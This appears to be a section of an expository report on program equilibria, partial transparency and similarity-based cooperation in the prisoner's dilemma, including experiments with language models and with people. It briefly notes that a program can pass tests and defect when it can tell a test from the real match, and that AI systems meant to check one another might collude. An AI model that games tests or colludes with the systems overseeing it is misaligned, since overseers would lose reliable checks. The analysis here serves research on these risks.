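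Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe programs that parse their opponent's code and adapt to it. This is closer to what the 2013 entrants tried to do than to DupocBot's search for a proof. A program that looks for suspicious patterns can work quickly, but its author has to anticipate the patterns, and an opponent can disguise them. Disguised code can't exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate too.

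The researchers also studied evolution in a population of agents with the three goals, and report that the agents converged on approximate program equilibria. By contrast, agents trained by trial and error in an earlier experiment that the researchers cite did not converge on cooperation, even though they could see each other's policies.

The results are hard to apply to the one-shot dilemma. Each match lasts ten rounds, so a program can reward or punish its opponent without reading any code. The agents also meet in ten successive stages, which gives them another reason to avoid provoking each other. To isolate the effect of reading code, an experiment would need to compare single-round matches in which programs can read each other's code with single-round matches in which they can't.

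## How much must the players know about each other?

The strongest assumption in the program approach is that each program can read its opponent's code, and so has all the information that determines the opponent's move. Few real players know nearly this much about each other. Even when the opponent is software, a player can often test it but not read its code.

Barasz and colleagues doubted that their results had direct implications for people, who have no "perfectly reliable exchange of source code". They thought governments and corporations might be more like the programs they studied, but didn't think applying the theorems to those would be straightforward either.

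Players who know nothing about each other's programs face the ordinary dilemma, where they should defect. The question is how much partial knowledge is enough for them to cooperate.

### Acting on a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model *partial transparency* by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the *transparency map*, determines which belief a program receives when its opponent submits a given program. If the map always gives the true program a probability of 100%, the programs are fully transparent. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the programs get no information about each other.

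To act on a belief, a program such as DupocBot works out what it would do against each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its *caution*.

Suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to its opponent being DupocBot, 30% to TitForTatBot and 20% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose combined probability is 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. If the opponent is DefectBot, the less cautious version gets -1. DupocBot can't be exploited when it reads its opponent's code, but it loses this guarantee when it acts on beliefs.

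### The disguised defector

Suppose a company sells two programs, DupocBot and DefectBot, and each player can see only that the other has bought one of them. Whichever program a player buys, the other player's belief about it is the same, 50% DupocBot and 50% DefectBot. Row's DupocBot has a caution of 0.5, so it cooperates. The table gives Row's payoff if Column also submits DupocBot.

| Caution of Column's DupocBot | Row submits DupocBot | Row submits DefectBot |
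|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | -1 | 0 |

DefectBot earns Row one point more in both cases. Column's program can't respond differently to Row's two options, so the original argument for defecting applies again.

Duclaux and colleagues generalise this example. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any move the player might want, some other program makes that move on that belief and looks exactly the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which each player submits a single program are exactly the equilibria in fixed moves of the original game. In the dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection:

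1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and Row's program cooperates.
2. Row could submit a lookalike that defects on the belief Row's program receives.
3. Column's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would make the same move.
4. Row would gain a point, so the two programs weren't in equilibrium after all.

The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which players choose their programs at random. Row's program might then receive any of several beliefs, and a lookalike that defects when given one belief might do worse when given another.

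Testing a program without reading its code can leave the same loophole. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves on certain test inputs, Row can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and defects on others. Such tests deter defection only if the program can't tell the real match from a test.

Most disguises are imperfect, so suppose that Column's program cooperates with probability q if Row's program cooperates, and with probability r if Row's program defects. Row should submit the cooperator if q - r is more than 1/3, which is also the condition under evidential decision theory for a player facing a similar opponent. For example, if Column's program cooperates with 90% of cooperators and 50% of defectors, the expected payoff is 1.7 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If it cooperates with 60% of defectors instead, the expected payoff for defecting rises to 1.8. The condition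 is the same under causal decision theory, because Row's choice of program affects whether Column's program cooperates.

### How much transparency was enough

To see how cooperation depends on transparency, Duclaux and colleagues returned to the eight programs from their experiments with full code reading. They built beliefs that give more weight to programs that resemble the true opponent, using two measures of resemblance:

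- **Behaviour:** the number of opponents against which two programs make different moves. DupocBot and TitForTatBot differ against two of the eight, while DupocBot and CooperateBot differ against five.
- **Code:** the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length.

They measured transparency by how much a player would learn on average from a report that named one program, drawn at random from the belief. Eight equally likely programs leave 3 bits of uncertainty, which three yes-or-no questions can settle. Transparency is the fraction of this uncertainty that the report removes. A report that always narrowed the eight programs to two equally likely ones would leave 1 bit, so transparency would be 2/3.

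They then varied transparency in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution. At each point, they found the equilibria and used replicator dynamics to simulate evolving populations. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

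| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the lowest thresholds, players need very little information about each other. At a transparency of 0.07, a player is about as uncertain as if seven programs were equally likely. That number falls to about six at 0.14 and about three at 0.48.

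At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended up defecting, except in three cases with behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling: at a transparency of 0.03 when caution was 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 when caution was 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 when caution was 0.9. In these cycling populations, both players cooperated in about 20% of matches over the long run.

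The result for a caution of 1 follows from how the beliefs are built. Unless transparency is complete, every belief assigns each of the eight programs a nonzero probability. A program with a caution of 1 therefore cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight, which only CooperateBot would do.

The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain the other thresholds. Whenever transparency is above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a program that recognised the whole pattern of probabilities could identify its opponent even at a transparency of 0.01. But these programs only add up probabilities and compare the total with α, so the thresholds depend on this rule as well as on the amount of information.

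The thresholds also depend on the unproved assumption that proofs of failed searches are too long for DupocBot to find. If DupocBot can find those proofs, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But at higher levels of caution, it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between, so no single threshold separates defection from cooperation.

All these results come from one preprint with eight toy programs, and the exact figures are unlikely to apply elsewhere. The preprint's motivation is the risk that AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead.

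### Seeing only a number

Players may be able to cooperate with even less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program only a single number indicating how different the two programs are. A mediator could supply this number, or the players might notice that their programs came from the same code base.

In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. One version of their game adds 1 to each of the payoffs used here, which doesn't affect the players' incentives.

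If both players submit a threshold of 1, the number is never above 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose that Row lowers its threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often:

1. The thresholds now differ by 0.2, so both programs see numbers between 0.2 and 1.2.
2. Row's program defects when its number is above 0.8, which happens 40% of the time. This saves Row 0.4 points on average.
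3. Column's program defects when its number is above 1, which happens 20% of the time. This loses Row 0.6 points on average.

Row's payoff therefore falls from 2 to 1.8. Lowering the threshold makes Row's program defect more, but it also makes the two programs less alike, and Column's program responds to that. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because Row's program already cooperates every time. So it is an equilibrium for both players to use a threshold of 1.

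In this example, cooperation requires that cooperating give the other player at least twice as many points as the cooperator gives up. If it gave the other player only 1.5 points, Row would gain by lowering its threshold to 0.8, because it would save 0.4 points and lose only 0.3. In other equilibria, both programs have thresholds of 0.5 and cooperate only half the time, or both have thresholds of 0 or less and always defect.

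The main theorem is another folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the other can force on them, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In this sense, even a single number that can only be 0 or 1 can support as much cooperation as full code reading. But the proof uses a measure designed for that outcome. The measure is 0 when the players submit the intended pair of programs and 1 when either deviates. CliqueBot makes much the same comparison, except that here the mediator makes it instead of the program.

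Oesterheld and colleagues get a narrower result with less contrived measures, which treat the players symmetrically, give their lowest values to exact copies, and reveal little about very different programs. With these measures and the payoffs used here, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players must give them equal payoffs. Otherwise, the player getting less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's program. These equilibria therefore exclude the unequal bargains that full code reading allows.

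Even when an equilibrium exists, learners may not find it. Pairs of neural networks took turns learning the best reply to each other in a more complicated dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays -1 and mutual defection pays -5. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of -5.26.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with similar programs and defect against different ones. The two networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially afterwards. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about -2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The networks had cooperated almost fully before training against each other, but unlearned part of this as they did so. Such cooperation can therefore survive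 further learning if something else establishes it first.

### Players who can't change the number

In these examples, players can change the number by submitting a different program. A player who is only told how similar the opponent is can't change it, and has to decide what the similarity implies.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random. The researchers collected only ten responses for each decision, so the cooperation rates are rough.

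Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for such players. Each player assumes that if it changed its strategy, the other would make the same change with probability s and otherwise keep its current strategy. With the payoffs used here, switching from mutual cooperation to defection gives an expected payoff of 3(1 - s). When s is more than 1/3, this is less than the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation. Timeless decision theory has the same threshold for r, the probability that both players are running the same computation.

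But a similarity score is not necessarily such a probability. Two models might answer 80% of the questions on a science test the same way and still reason differently about the dilemma. In the experiments, the subject matter used to calculate the score barely affected cooperation, and some models responded even to scores based on random noise. Three models cooperated at least sometimes when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The models were responding partly to the suggestion of similarity, whether or not the score was informative about their opponent.

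### Can people tell who will cooperate?

People can form an impression of a stranger by talking to them, though they have no mediator to give them a score. In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether such impressions predict how people play. Groups of three students who had never met talked for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a one-shot dilemma with one another. The students predicted one another's moves better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy.

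Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016, *We can see inside*) ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of the original study and two earlier replications. The six studies contain 1,368 predictions by about 700 students. The first of the new studies found no sign of accurate prediction, but all six together supported the original result.

Predicting better than chance may not be enough to give cooperators an advantage. Suppose that people cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate, and that they identify cooperators and defectors equally accurately. With the payoffs used in this report's examples, cooperators do better than defectors only if people judge correctly more than 67% of the time. The payoffs in four of the six studies, including the original, raise this threshold to 75%, and those in the other two raise it to about 84%. At 60% accuracy, people would beat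 random guessing, but defectors would still earn more than cooperators.

In other experiments, players have predicted less accurately. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, also had students talk in groups of three, but didn't tell them that a dilemma would follow. The students predicted one another's moves no better than chance. Only people who watched videos of the conversations without knowing about the game came close to doing better. Players who expect a game may be easier to predict because they can discuss it and make promises, which gives their partners something relevant to judge.

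Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, list three earlier studies that found that people could predict cooperation accurately and twelve with mixed or negative results. In their own experiment, raters from around the world guessed the first moves of students in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The raters saw a short video, a photograph, a gender label or only an identification number. They did better than chance with a video or photograph, but no better than with the gender label alone.

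This kind of accuracy gives a player no reason to cooperate. A player's gender is the same whether they cooperate or defect, so a partner who relies on it will treat a cooperator and a defector of the same gender alike. In the earlier example's terms, q equals r, however accurate the predictions are across the population. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner's impression depends on what this particular player is going to do.

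A visible trait linked to cooperation could still help cooperators evolve if they used it to find one another. Richard Dawkins's example was a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to cooperate with others who have green beards. Schniter and Shields point out that this works only until defectors can fake the beard.
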